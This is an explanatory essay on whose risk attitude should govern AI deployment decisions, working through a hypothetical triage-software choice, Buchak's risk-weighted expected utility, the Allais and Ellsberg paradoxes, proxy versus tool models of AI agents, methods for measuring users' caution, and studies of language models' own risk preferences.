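# Whose Risk Attitude Should Determine Which AI System Gets Deployed

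## What is a risk attitude, and how can it decide between two AI systems?

A risk attitude is how much weight a decision-maker gives to worse possible outcomes relative to better ones, holding their values and probabilities fixed. The concept is part of decision theory, the study of how people choose, and should choose, under uncertainty. It matters for deploying AI because systems fail in different patterns. One system may make small mistakes every week, while another runs well for years and then does a great deal of damage at once. Two people who agree on all the facts about these systems and care about the same things can still disagree about which one to deploy because their risk attitudes differ.

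In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) give the example of Nate and Kate, who are each deciding where to eat out. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Each thinks the chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant is 50 percent and knows the mediocre one will seat them. They differ only in how they approach the risk, so Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one.

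Kate's caution affects only her own dinner, but the people who choose an AI system are seldom the only ones who live with the result. It therefore matters whose risk attitude guides the choice.

### Two triage systems

In a hypothetical case, a hospital network wants to buy software for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Five parties have a stake in which product it buys. The developer is the company that builds the software, and the deployer is the hospital network that puts it to use. The users are the nurses who operate it at the admissions desk. The bystanders are the patients, who bear the system's risks but neither chose it nor operate it. The regulator is the public authority that decides what developers may sell, and on what conditions. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* also defines the deployer and the developer, which it calls the "provider". An annex to the Act lists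 emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses.

Two products reach the final round at the same price. They differ only in how often they cause serious harm, which here means that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because the software ranked the patient too low.

| System | Serious harms in a year, whole network | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 10, for certain | 10 |
| Variable | 2 with probability 0.9, 60 with probability 0.1 | 7.8 |

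The 60-harm year might come from a faulty update that reaches every hospital on the same day, a case of correlated failure.

These numbers are much starker than any in the published record. In the studies reviewed in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, the tools rated between 2 and 17.2 percent of cases as less urgent than they were, and no study reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. But those rates come from samples of a few hundred assessments, which provide a good deal of information about everyday errors and almost none about a fault that occurs one year in ten.

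### Choosing by the average

The standard theory of rational choice is expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is in the chooser's eyes. To get an option's expected utility, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Counting each serious harm as minus 1 gives:

Steady: 1 × (−10) = −10

Variable: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−60) = −7.8

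A risk-neutral chooser ranks options by this average alone, and so picks the variable system. There is a good case for this choice, because the variable system would cause about 22 fewer serious harms over ten years on average. But the network would also face a roughly two-in-three chance of at least one 60-harm year in that decade, if the years are independent.

Some tests of AI systems already contain an average of this kind. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They multiply the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches, and subtract the result from 1. A low-severity breach counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 40 percent of its tasks and one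 that commits a high-severity breach in 10 percent therefore both score 0.9, so the score is risk-neutral between them. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard constraint, because in an average, good marks elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe.

The EU AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the definition includes no rule for combining them. Multiplying the two fits the definition, and so does giving severe outcomes extra weight.

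### Giving the bad year more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out a theory that makes room for such a chooser. In risk-weighted expected utility, as Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, sets it out, a decision has three ingredients: utilities, probabilities and a risk function. For an option with two possible outcomes the formula is:

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

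Here u is utility, p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is the risk function. The chooser starts with the utility of the worse outcome, the least the option can deliver, and adds the improvement the better outcome would bring, multiplied by r(p). The function r goes from 0 when p is 0 to 1 when p is 1, and never decreases as p increases. If r(p) equals p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is less than p, the chooser is risk-averse and gives an uncertain improvement less weight than its probability.

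Set r(p) to p squared. The variable system's better outcome has probability 0.9, so r(p) is 0.81, and the improvement from 60 harms to 2 is worth 58:

Variable: −60 + 0.81 × 58 = −13.02

The steady system still scores −10, since a certain outcome keeps its value under any risk function. The choice has flipped because the 60-harm year now has a weight of 0.19 in the sum, up from 0.10. Nobody has revised a probability or changed their view of how bad a harm is.

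We can measure a chooser's caution by letting the risk function be p to the power k, where a higher k means more risk aversion.

| k | Score of the variable system | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (risk-neutral) | −7.80 | Variable |
| 1.2 | −8.89 | Variable |
| 1.41 | about −10 | Tie |
| 2 | −13.02 | Steady |
| 3 | −17.72 | Steady |

The tipping point is more informative than any single score, because the theory doesn't favor the square over other curves. Buchak uses the square for illustration, in the case of a man choosing between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job. With it, the start-up's value drops from 4.01 to 3.10, below the job's 4, so he stays with the job. In the hospital case, the purchase reverses once k exceeds about 1.41, which is a fairly mild departure from neutrality.

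As k rises without limit, the variable system's score falls towards −60 and only the worst case counts, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Buchak can treat maximin as an extreme form of risk sensitivity only by loosening her conditions on the risk function, and that doing so conflicts with her view that any improvement in a possible outcome should count for something. Under maximin, cutting the harms of a good year from 2 to 0 would add nothing to the variable system's appeal.

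These calculations all concern the network's total harm. If harm falls on patients at random, each patient is less likely to be harmed with the variable system than with the steady one. A patient who cares only about their own safety therefore has no reason to prefer the steady system, however risk-averse they are. The argument for the steady system applies only to someone who cares how large the total might get.

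### Two reasons to be cautious

A person may prefer the steady system for a reason that expected utility theory can explain without a risk function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than a coin flip between none and two. One of them cannot tolerate more than one cup, so the second is worth nothing to her. Her preference reflects diminishing marginal utility, in which each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The other drinker has "pure" risk aversion. She would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but she wants a guaranteed minimum and would give it up only for a very large prize.

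A hospital board member can reason like the first drinker. Suppose the network's intensive care wards can handle about 20 seriously harmed patients a year, and the board member counts every harm beyond the twentieth as twice as bad because those patients get worse treatment. A 60-harm year then counts as 100, and the variable system's average becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8, so the steady system has the higher expected utility. A colleague who counts all harms equally and still wants the steady system is risk-averse in the pure sense. If the network opens more intensive care beds, the board member should switch to the variable system, but the colleague has no reason to.

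Some economists and philosophers represent both kinds of caution with a single curved utility function. But the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if someone maximises expected utility and turns down a coin-flip between losing $100 and winning $110 at any level of wealth, they must also turn down a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so it is difficult to explain ordinary caution over small bets by diminishing marginal utility alone.

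### Is pure risk aversion rational?

Pure risk aversion is common, but people dispute whether it is a mistake. Much of the dispute goes back to a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which will win.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
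| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility. If the utility of $0 is zero, preferring A to B implies that 11 tickets for $1 million are worth more than 10 tickets for $5 million, and preferring D to C implies the reverse. Yet according to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, many people stand by both choices after careful thought.

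Buchak's theory can accommodate preferring A to B and D to C. Thoma and Weisberg, in a 2017 critique of her work, describe a model with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. With those utilities and the squared risk function, A scores 1 against 0.9901 for B, and D scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for C. The chooser gives up B's chance of a bigger prize to keep a guaranteed million, but neither C nor D guarantees a prize.

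Defenders of expected utility reply that tickets 1 to 89 pay the same within each pair, so they should not affect the comparison. The choice that remains is the same in both pairs. The principle behind this reply is called independence (in another version, the sure-thing principle), and many theorists find it hard to deny. Others try to save both the choices and the theory by redescribing the prizes. They say that ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than just ending up with nothing, because it comes with regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) objects that the same kind of redescription could excuse any violation of the theory.

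The most widely discussed objection to Buchak concerns plans. Suppose the chooser above, who prefers A to B, resolves before the draw to take the sure million whatever happens. She then learns that the winning ticket lies between 90 and 100, and is offered the choice again. A sure million still scores 1, but a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million scores about 1.65, so she abandons her plan, though she knew from the start that this might happen. Critics consider this irrational. Buchak argues that none of the arguments for expected utility as the only rational rule succeeds. Thoma and Weisberg object instead that money is itself a gamble over the things it might buy, and that once the theory allows for this, the Allais choices no longer fit it easily. Buchak takes up their objection in *Replies to Commentators*. Rival theories permit risk aversion in other ways, so the case for permitting it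 does not depend on Buchak's formula.

The dispute is still open, and it matters a great deal to the hospital. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, describes a patient who must either lose two years of life for certain or accept a 10 percent chance of losing eighteen. The average loss from the gamble is 1.8 years, and she finds it intuitive that a reasonable person could choose either option. If that is right, the five parties might agree on every number in the triage comparison and still disagree about which system to deploy, and further testing would not settle the disagreement. If expected utility theory is right, anyone who counts all harms equally and still wants the steady system is making an error, and the parties should argue only about values and probabilities.

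### What looks like a risk attitude but is something else

Someone who calls the variable system "too risky" in a meeting or survey may not be expressing a risk attitude. There are at least four other possible explanations for the remark.

Someone can prefer the steady system without being risk-averse, because she estimates the probabilities differently. A nurse who has watched a similar product fail might put the chance of a 60-harm year at 15 percent. The variable system then averages 10.7 harms, so she prefers the steady one even though she is risk-neutral. She would do so at any probability above about 13.8 percent. A chooser with a k of 1.41 who believes the probability is 10 percent gives the bad year that same 13.8 percent weight, so nobody could tell from this one purchase whether a buyer was risk-averse or had estimated a higher probability. But the nurse's disagreement is about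 a fact, and better failure records could resolve it.

Different values can have the same effect. A patients' group might care about public trust in the emergency department, which the count of harms leaves out, and consider the loss of trust after a 60-harm year as bad as 30 more harms. By its count, the variable system averages the equivalent of 10.8 harms a year. The line between values and risk attitudes is blurred, because some people dislike exposure to risk in itself, and Clatterbuck and colleagues note that one can treat this dislike as just another thing a person values. Even so, it helps to ask whether someone objects to what might happen or to how much weight that possibility gets.

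Interests are easier to miss. Suppose the developer must compensate the network for each serious harm, but the contract caps compensation at ten harms a year. With the steady system, the developer pays for ten every year. With the variable system, it pays for two in a good year and ten in a bad one. It never pays more with the variable system, so even an extremely risk-averse developer would recommend it. The recommendation looks bold, but the developer makes it because the network bears the cost of harms eleven to sixty in a bad year.

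Finally, people dislike unknown probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic 1961 example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. One ball is drawn. Most people would rather win $100 if it is red than if it is black. Most would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. In both cases they pick the bet whose odds they know. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish it from the wish to avoid the worst outcome.

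In the hospital example, suppose the developer can say only that the chance of a 60-harm year is between 2 and 18 percent, with 10 percent as its best guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several cautious rules, including one that ranks each option by its average under the least favourable probability. At 18 percent the variable system averages 12.44 harms, so this rule selects the steady system. The network could find out which kind of caution is at work by paying for enough testing to establish that the chance is 10 percent. A chooser who disliked only the ambiguity would then switch to the variable system, while one with a k of 2 would still refuse it.

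## Should an AI system be as cautious as the person it acts for?

The hospital network's choice of triage software affects thousands of people at once, but in the simplest version of the problem, one person bears the outcome of someone else's choice. The patient in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* must either lose two years of life for certain or accept a 10 percent chance of losing eighteen. Suppose she is unconscious, and a relative, a doctor or an AI system has to choose her treatment. Suppose also that the chooser values her years as she does and agrees with her about the probabilities. The chooser then only has to decide how much weight to give the possible loss of eighteen years.

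That weight can easily change the decision. If the risk function is p to the power k, as in the triage example, Buchak's formula gives the gamble a score of −18 + 0.9^k × 18. A risk-neutral chooser prefers the gamble, but with a k of 2 it scores −3.42, which is worse than the certain loss at −2. The options tie at a k of about 1.12, so even a slightly cautious patient would give up the two years. A risk-neutral system acting for her would choose the gamble instead.

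### Three answers

Thoma sets out three possible answers. On the deferential answer, the chooser must apply the patient's risk attitude, or a best guess at it. On the permissive answer, the chooser may apply any reasonable risk attitude, including the chooser's own. On the required answer, everyone must apply one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, when choosing for others, whatever the patient thinks.

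Buchak defends deference by arguing that a person's risk attitude helps determine what is in her interest. Two patients may value each year of life equally, yet the gamble may be good for one and bad for the other. Other philosophers appeal to autonomy, and Lisa Hecht argues that overriding someone's risk attitude is objectionably paternalistic. The autonomy argument is strongest when the chooser stands in for someone who would normally decide for herself, especially if she has left instructions. It is weaker for a health official deciding which treatments to fund, because that decision doesn't belong to the patient.

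Often nobody knows the patient's risk attitude. Buchak's rule is then to choose as if the patient had the most risk-averse reasonable attitude. This is a version of the required answer, which according to Thoma has explicit defenders mainly for cases where the attitude is unknown. Buchak thinks a cautious person could fault someone who gambled on their behalf, but no reasonable person could fault someone for being too careful. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late, even if it turned out that everyone would have preferred to take the risk.

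Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt Buchak's rule that someone choosing for a patient whose attitude to risk is unknown should be cautious. If a financial adviser is more cautious than the client, the client is less likely to lose her savings, but she can reasonably complain that she is also less likely to get a large return. Someone who thinks the loss matters more than the missed gain is already risk-averse, so Buchak seems to assume the caution that the rule recommends. Buchak has since also defended the rule by treating the choice as a matter of fairness among the patient's possible future selves, with priority given to the worst off. Thoma replies that this argument seems to support caution even when the patient's attitude is known, a case in which Buchak thinks the chooser should defer to that attitude.

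The philosopher Luc Bovens makes the best argument for the permissive answer. He thinks it is reasonable for people to choose more conservatively for others than those others would choose for themselves, even if their own choices would be rational and fully informed. The chooser is responsible for what happens, and a doctor may decide that she cannot let a patient lose eighteen years "on my watch". Thoma points out that the reason cannot just be to spare the doctor guilt, since she is supposed to be choosing for the patient. Bovens must mean that the chooser may set the level of caution. But then it is hard to see why a chooser may only be more cautious than the patient and never bolder. With an AI system, the argument also has to apply to people such as the developer or the clinician who relies on it, because they answer for a bad outcome.

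Hecht makes a case for taking risks when the patient's risk attitude is unknown. An aid programme, for example, might have to choose between two options for a destitute family. The safe option is certain to leave them destitute, while the risky one has a one-in-three chance of lifting them out of poverty and otherwise leaves them slightly worse off. Buchak's rule favours the safe option. Hecht argues that the chooser may gamble if the gamble could bring someone up to a minimally decent life. Julian Jonker concludes instead that the vulnerability of the poor is an especially strong reason for caution. The answer seems to depend heavily on how much worse off the family could become.

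People do not seem to follow any of these rules consistently. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that people's choices for others had little relation to their predictions of what those others would choose. In some settings people were more cautious for others than for themselves, and in other settings they were bolder. This suggests that most people feel no strong duty to defer, though they could be wrong about that.

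### Is caution part of what a person values?

To make progress, Thoma considers a case where the doctor picks the gamble for a cautious patient and it pays off, so she loses no years. Thoma asks whether the patient has been deprived of anything she cared about.

On one reading she has not, because her risk attitude was only a way of pursuing what she valued, years of life, and she got them. This is Buchak's own reading, which Thoma calls instrumental. On the other reading, which Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley defend, people care about chances as well as outcomes. Even though the result was good, the doctor made the patient face a 10 percent chance of losing eighteen years, which she did not want to face.

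If caution is part of what a patient values, the usual reasons for respecting her values apply to it too. Some people think a person's desires determine what is good for her, or are the best evidence of it. On that view, the patient's desire for safety would count along with her other desires.

The case for deference is weaker on the instrumental reading. A doctor who gambles is still trying to save the patient years of life, and in a way that a reasonable person could choose, so it is hard to say that the doctor is working against the patient's interests. Autonomy is then the only reason left to defer, and Thoma doubts that it covers every habit people have when choosing. She imagines a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. Handing this shopper the one on the right would not wrong her. A person's caution may matter more than the shopper's habit, perhaps because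 it is part of their character or resembles a resolution they have made. But they may still not want others to copy it. For example, someone too timid to ask for a pay rise might want an agent who would ask for one.

This is awkward for Buchak, who holds the instrumental reading and also thinks we have a duty to defer to known risk attitudes. She can't easily base this duty on the patient's good. In later work with Jacob Nebel, she suggests that when reasonable risk attitudes disagree about two gambles, there may be no fact about which is better for the person. Thoma adds that one patient may be cautious in both ways, and that the two kinds of caution would be hard to tell apart in practice.

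### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents and describe two models of how an agent might relate to its user. A proxy agent represents the user and should copy the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is a product for getting good results, and its developer fixes the risk attitude or allows only a narrow range. The proxy model fits best if people value caution for its own sake, and the tool model fits best if they value it only as a means to an end.

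The agent's job matters too. An assistant that answers email and accepts meetings in a user's name is a proxy in the way an executor or a press representative is. If it takes risks the user would never take, it misrepresents the user to other people. A travel agent, by contrast, is there to find a good trip. For agents like that, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a menu like the one the brokerage Charles Schwab offers investors:

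| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Growth of $10,000, 1970–2014 | Maximum loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

The performance figures are hypothetical, but an investor can use them to compare what each level of caution would have meant, without having to describe her own risk attitude. The menu is also limited, since none of the portfolios is all stocks.

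Many designs fall between a pure proxy and a fixed tool. An agent could copy its user's risk attitude but refuse extreme settings. It could start risk-neutral and become somewhat more cautious as it learns that its user is cautious, or it could be more cautious with large sums of money than with restaurant bookings.

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have a duty of care to limit reckless settings. A developer who knows that a setting is dangerous and takes no adequate precautions is reckless, and one who never tested it is negligent. They therefore want developers to test agents at different levels of caution and publish the results. For a travel agent, these could include the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. Developers should probably not sell some settings, such as one that makes a financial agent put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets.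 Extreme caution about one risk can also lead to recklessness about another. To make sure a punctual passenger gets to work on time, a self-driving car might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, which endangers the passenger and everyone else on the road.

The obvious objection is that an informed adult may gamble with her own savings. A partial answer is that a human financial adviser can't stop a client from putting everything into cryptocurrency, but he doesn't have to help. It is harder to say what a developer should refuse to help with, because developers have interests of their own. A bold agent may expose its developer to lawsuits, while an overcautious one may only disappoint its users. Thoma has also argued elsewhere that a designer who controls many such choices may have reason to see risk differently from any single user. Clatterbuck and colleagues favor the tool model.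 OpenAI, which makes AI agents, funded their work, but part of their case is that it is very hard to find out how cautious a user is, a technical problem that doesn't depend on what developers want.

### Could users set their own level of caution?

Deferring to users through a slider from "cautious" to "bold" is harder than it looks, because it requires knowing what a given user's setting should be. Economists have several methods for measuring risk attitudes, which Clatterbuck and colleagues review with AI agents in mind.

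In a price list, people make a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Charles Holt and Susan Laury's 2002 version has ten rows. The safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is 10 percent in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points with each row. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times and then switches, and a risk-averse person switches later. Between 56 and 81 percent of Holt and Laury's participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition. A travel agent could offer users similar choices between routes. One route might take 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours otherwise, and another might take 8 hours with probability 0.4 and 20 hours otherwise. Both average 15.2 hours, so a user who cares only about the average would have no preference. The agent could then improve the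 riskier route until the user accepts it.

Price lists are tiring, and the order of the rows can influence the answers. A simpler method is to show people random pairs of lotteries, one pair at a time. Each choice is easy, but researchers then need a statistical model to estimate a person's risk attitude from the answers.

An agent could also watch what its user does. An investment agent might study past trades, which involved real money. But records of behaviour seldom include the options a person considered and rejected, and an agent can misread the motives behind them. A traveller who always arrives at the airport three hours early may be risk-averse, or may just overestimate how long the queues will be.

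These methods often disagree. A 2014 review by Holt and Laury found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method. In their earlier experiments, people were more cautious with real payoffs than with hypothetical ones, and they became more cautious as the stakes rose only when the payoffs were real. People also behave differently when selling a lottery than when buying one, and someone who risks missing flights may be very careful with a pension. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure. A client who picks the safest investment every year may end up with the poor retirement she feared, so an agent that follows her yearly choices may act against her long-term caution.

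Cruder questions seem to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, and found that the answers predicted their general behaviour fairly reliably. When people rated themselves separately on areas such as driving, health and money, a single underlying factor accounted for about 60 percent of the variation. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose that AI agents start from a question like this, with answers from 0 to 10. A travel agent would get a user who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, one who answers 4 to 6 three hours before, and one who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent would then adjust as it learned about the user's travel habits, without applying those lessons to the user's health or savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues have not yet tested this scheme.

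Users could also explain their risk attitude in words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested how well this works with 267 people. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. For each person, two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the person's choices from 13 new pairs. The agent that saw the earlier choices predicted 74 percent correctly, and the agent that saw the written instructions predicted 71 percent. An agent needed to see only two past choices to match the accuracy of the one with instructions.

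The gap between the two agents is small, and about a quarter of the participants did better with instructions. Instructions written by an AI that had faced the same choices worked about as well as the choice data, so a risk attitude can be put into words, even if most people struggle to do it. Both agents still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong, though some of those errors may come from people who would not choose the same way twice. When Ellis and Huang asked participants to pick one of the agents to act for them, participants chose the more accurate one no more often than chance, which is more worrying for user-set caution.

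### Setting a clinical alarm

In medicine, a level of caution often takes the form of an alarm threshold. Suppose an AI system reads a breast scan and estimates the probability of cancer. Above some threshold it recommends a biopsy. Call the harm of a false alarm F, the harm of a missed case M and the probability of cancer p. Staying silent costs p × M on average, and raising the alarm costs (1 − p) × F. Silence is the worse choice when p is higher than this threshold:

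Threshold = F / (F + M)

If a patient thinks a missed cancer is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, her threshold for having a biopsy is a 10 percent chance of cancer. If she thinks it is 49 times as bad, her threshold is 2 percent. Two patients who hold these different views but have the same scan and a 7 percent chance of cancer should therefore get different recommendations.

The formula is risk-neutral. It compares average harms, and the ratio between F and M expresses a patient's values about the two kinds of error, so the second patient's lower threshold reflects those values rather than risk aversion. Risk aversion would lower the threshold further. A third patient might agree that a missed cancer is 9 times as bad as a false alarm but have a k of 2. For her, having cancer is the worse possibility whatever the system recommends, so she gives it extra weight. Her 93 percent chance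 of being healthy counts as 0.93 squared, or 0.865, and cancer gets the remaining 0.135. The weighted harm of staying silent is now 0.135 × 9, or about 1.22, compared with only 0.865 for raising the alarm.

| Missed cancer compared with unnecessary biopsy | Risk attitude | Threshold | Biopsy at 7 percent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 times as bad | Risk-neutral | 10% | No |
| 49 times as bad | Risk-neutral | 2% | Yes |
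| 9 times as bad | Risk-averse (k = 2) | about 5.1% | Yes |

A risk-neutral patient who thought a missed cancer was about 18.5 times as bad as a false alarm would have the same 5.1 percent threshold as the third patient. Both would give the same answer on a questionnaire that recorded only their preferred threshold. The difference between them matters if Thoma is right, because a doctor should respect a patient's view of how bad an error is but may have less reason to copy the patient's instrumental risk attitude.

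Developers can build in a single threshold and show only the recommendation, but this imposes the same weighting of errors on every patient. They could instead show the probability and leave the decision to the patient and the clinician, or let the system adjust its threshold to the patient's answers. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a commentary in *Nature Medicine* in which the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argue for putting the patient's values first. They point out that patients differ in how they weigh an unnecessary procedure against a missed condition.

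A tailored system still needs a default for patients who have no view or prefer not to give one. It also needs accurate probabilities. If the third patient's chance of cancer is really 3 percent, the system has recommended a biopsy that she would not want by her own standards.

### How cautious are language models?

People also ask general-purpose chatbots for help with risky decisions. These chatbots usually have no caution setting, but recent studies suggest that the language models behind them have fairly stable risk attitudes of their own.

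In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), Sun, Min and colleagues gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone in uncertain wind, assigning urgency levels to patients and dividing money between investments. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision. The researchers compared decisions made at the same danger rating, so that a model did not count as cautious just because it rated the danger higher. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. All six fell within a narrow band near the middle of the human range. The method separates caution from beliefs about danger, but separates it less well from values, because a model that rates a patient as urgent may do so because it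 gives great weight to the harm of a missed emergency.

A larger study, *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026), looked at the advice models give. It tested 54 models and 547 people, and kept the 29 models whose answers were competent and consistent enough to interpret. Some of the people described dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. The models' replies differed considerably from one another. On the career question, one recommended going ahead without hesitation, and another suggested treating the change as a controlled experiment. Overall, the models were slightly more risk-averse than people and varied less.

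Fish and colleagues also found that a model's answers to a personality-style survey about risk predicted how bold its advice was, while its choices between lotteries did not. The same survey predicted which advice people preferred, and lottery choices again did not. This fits the evidence that broad questions about risk measure people's attitudes better than lotteries do. The survey also gave a rough prediction for five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

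Fish and colleagues found no clear evidence that models gave bolder advice to more risk-tolerant people. Models recommended the riskier option 3.2 percentage points more often for each extra point on a person's seven-point survey score, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect. For each extra point on the model's own score, the increase was 5.1 percentage points and statistically significant. The two estimates are close enough that the user's attitude may still have a modest effect. The models also saw only the text of the dilemma, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do if the user told them how cautious to be.

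Models do respond to instructions about how much risk to take. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. One version of Meta's Llama model scored 25.6 with a neutral prompt, 42.2 when told to be aggressive and 14.7 when told to be cautious. Prompts gave only rough control, however. Further training on choices that reflected a target risk attitude was more stable, but it would be a cumbersome way to suit each user. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the exact scores probably no longer apply.

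The match can also depend on the language and the developer. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, found that two older models were more risk-averse than the people whose choices they were predicting. With data from Nanjing and Hong Kong, the predictions were further off in Chinese than in English. Ellis and Huang repeated their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar accuracy, but Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow a person's written instructions when they conflicted with that person's past choices. A user who describes herself as bold but has always chosen carefully could therefore get a different level of caution from each model.

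## Does the right level of caution change when one choice covers millions of uses?

A relative who picks a treatment for an unconscious patient decides for one person, while a company that designs an AI system to make such choices sets a rule for every patient the system is used on. A gamble that looks too risky for one patient may look sensible as a policy for a hundred thousand, because good and bad results tend to balance out. If they do, the designer has a reason to be less cautious than the people the system serves.

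### The moral proxy problem

When an AI system takes a risk, it may not be clear whose decision it is making. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. The system might stand in for a "low-level" agent, meaning its user or the kind of person whose job it has taken over, such as a driver, or for a "high-level" agent who controls many copies, such as the designer or a regulator. A driver deals with one emergency, while the designer's choice applies to every emergency the copies will meet.

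Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will save one person for certain. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second accident offers 1.5 lives on average, so a risk-neutral centre goes there. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue even after reflection, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. With Buchak's formula and a k of 2, the second accident scores 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, less than the one life saved at the first.

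Suppose a designer must settle a hundred such choices with a single rule, and the rescues succeed or fail independently. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average and fewer than 100 only if at least 67 rescues fail. Thoma puts the chance of that at under 0.5 percent, and it is in fact about 0.04 percent. She thinks insisting on the safe policy here would be unreasonably cautious. A designer with a k of 2 would agree, because with that risk function an option's score is the average of the worse of two independent tries, which is about 142 lives for the bolder policy.

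Her other example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out two deaths, even though this causes more deaths on average. Over 100,000 independent repetitions, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7 percent.

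Thoma concludes that a system acting for a designer or regulator should be risk-neutral in each choice, while one acting for a user should be allowed some caution. Engineers usually aim for risk neutrality already. They write a function that scores outcomes and program or train the system to get the highest average score. Thoma thinks this amounts to taking the designer's side without arguing for it.

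### Is "almost certainly better" a good reason?

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes a bet with the same arithmetic as the rescue case. At lunch, he offered some colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. He would come out ahead if he won at least 34 of them, just as the designer needs at least 34 successful rescues to beat the safe policy.

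Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake. If the colleague would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth he might reach during the series, he would want to stop before the hundredth toss, whatever had happened so far. So a series of 100 is no better for him than a series of 99, and the same reasoning applies to the ninety-ninth toss and so on back to the first. An expected-utility maximiser who would always refuse one toss must therefore refuse the whole series.

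Samuelson also criticised the idea that a high chance of coming out ahead is enough to justify a bet. Someone who always picked the option more likely to leave them better off would accept a 51 percent chance of winning a million dollars against a 49 percent chance of losing a million. A chooser also has to consider how bad the less likely outcome would be. Some behavioural economists reply that it is wrong-headed to refuse a long series of good independent bets out of faith in expected utility theory (reported in Ross 1999, *Adding Risks*).

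Samuelson's theorem is less of a problem for the rescue designer than for Samuelson's colleague. It applies only if the designer would prefer the certain rescue no matter how many people the system had already saved. Under expected utility theory, this means that each life saved must count for more than the next two combined, so the first would count for more than 55 times as much as the tenth. Hardly anyone values lives that way. A designer who counts lives equally and maximises expected utility is already risk-neutral, so the hundred-case policy needs no special defence.

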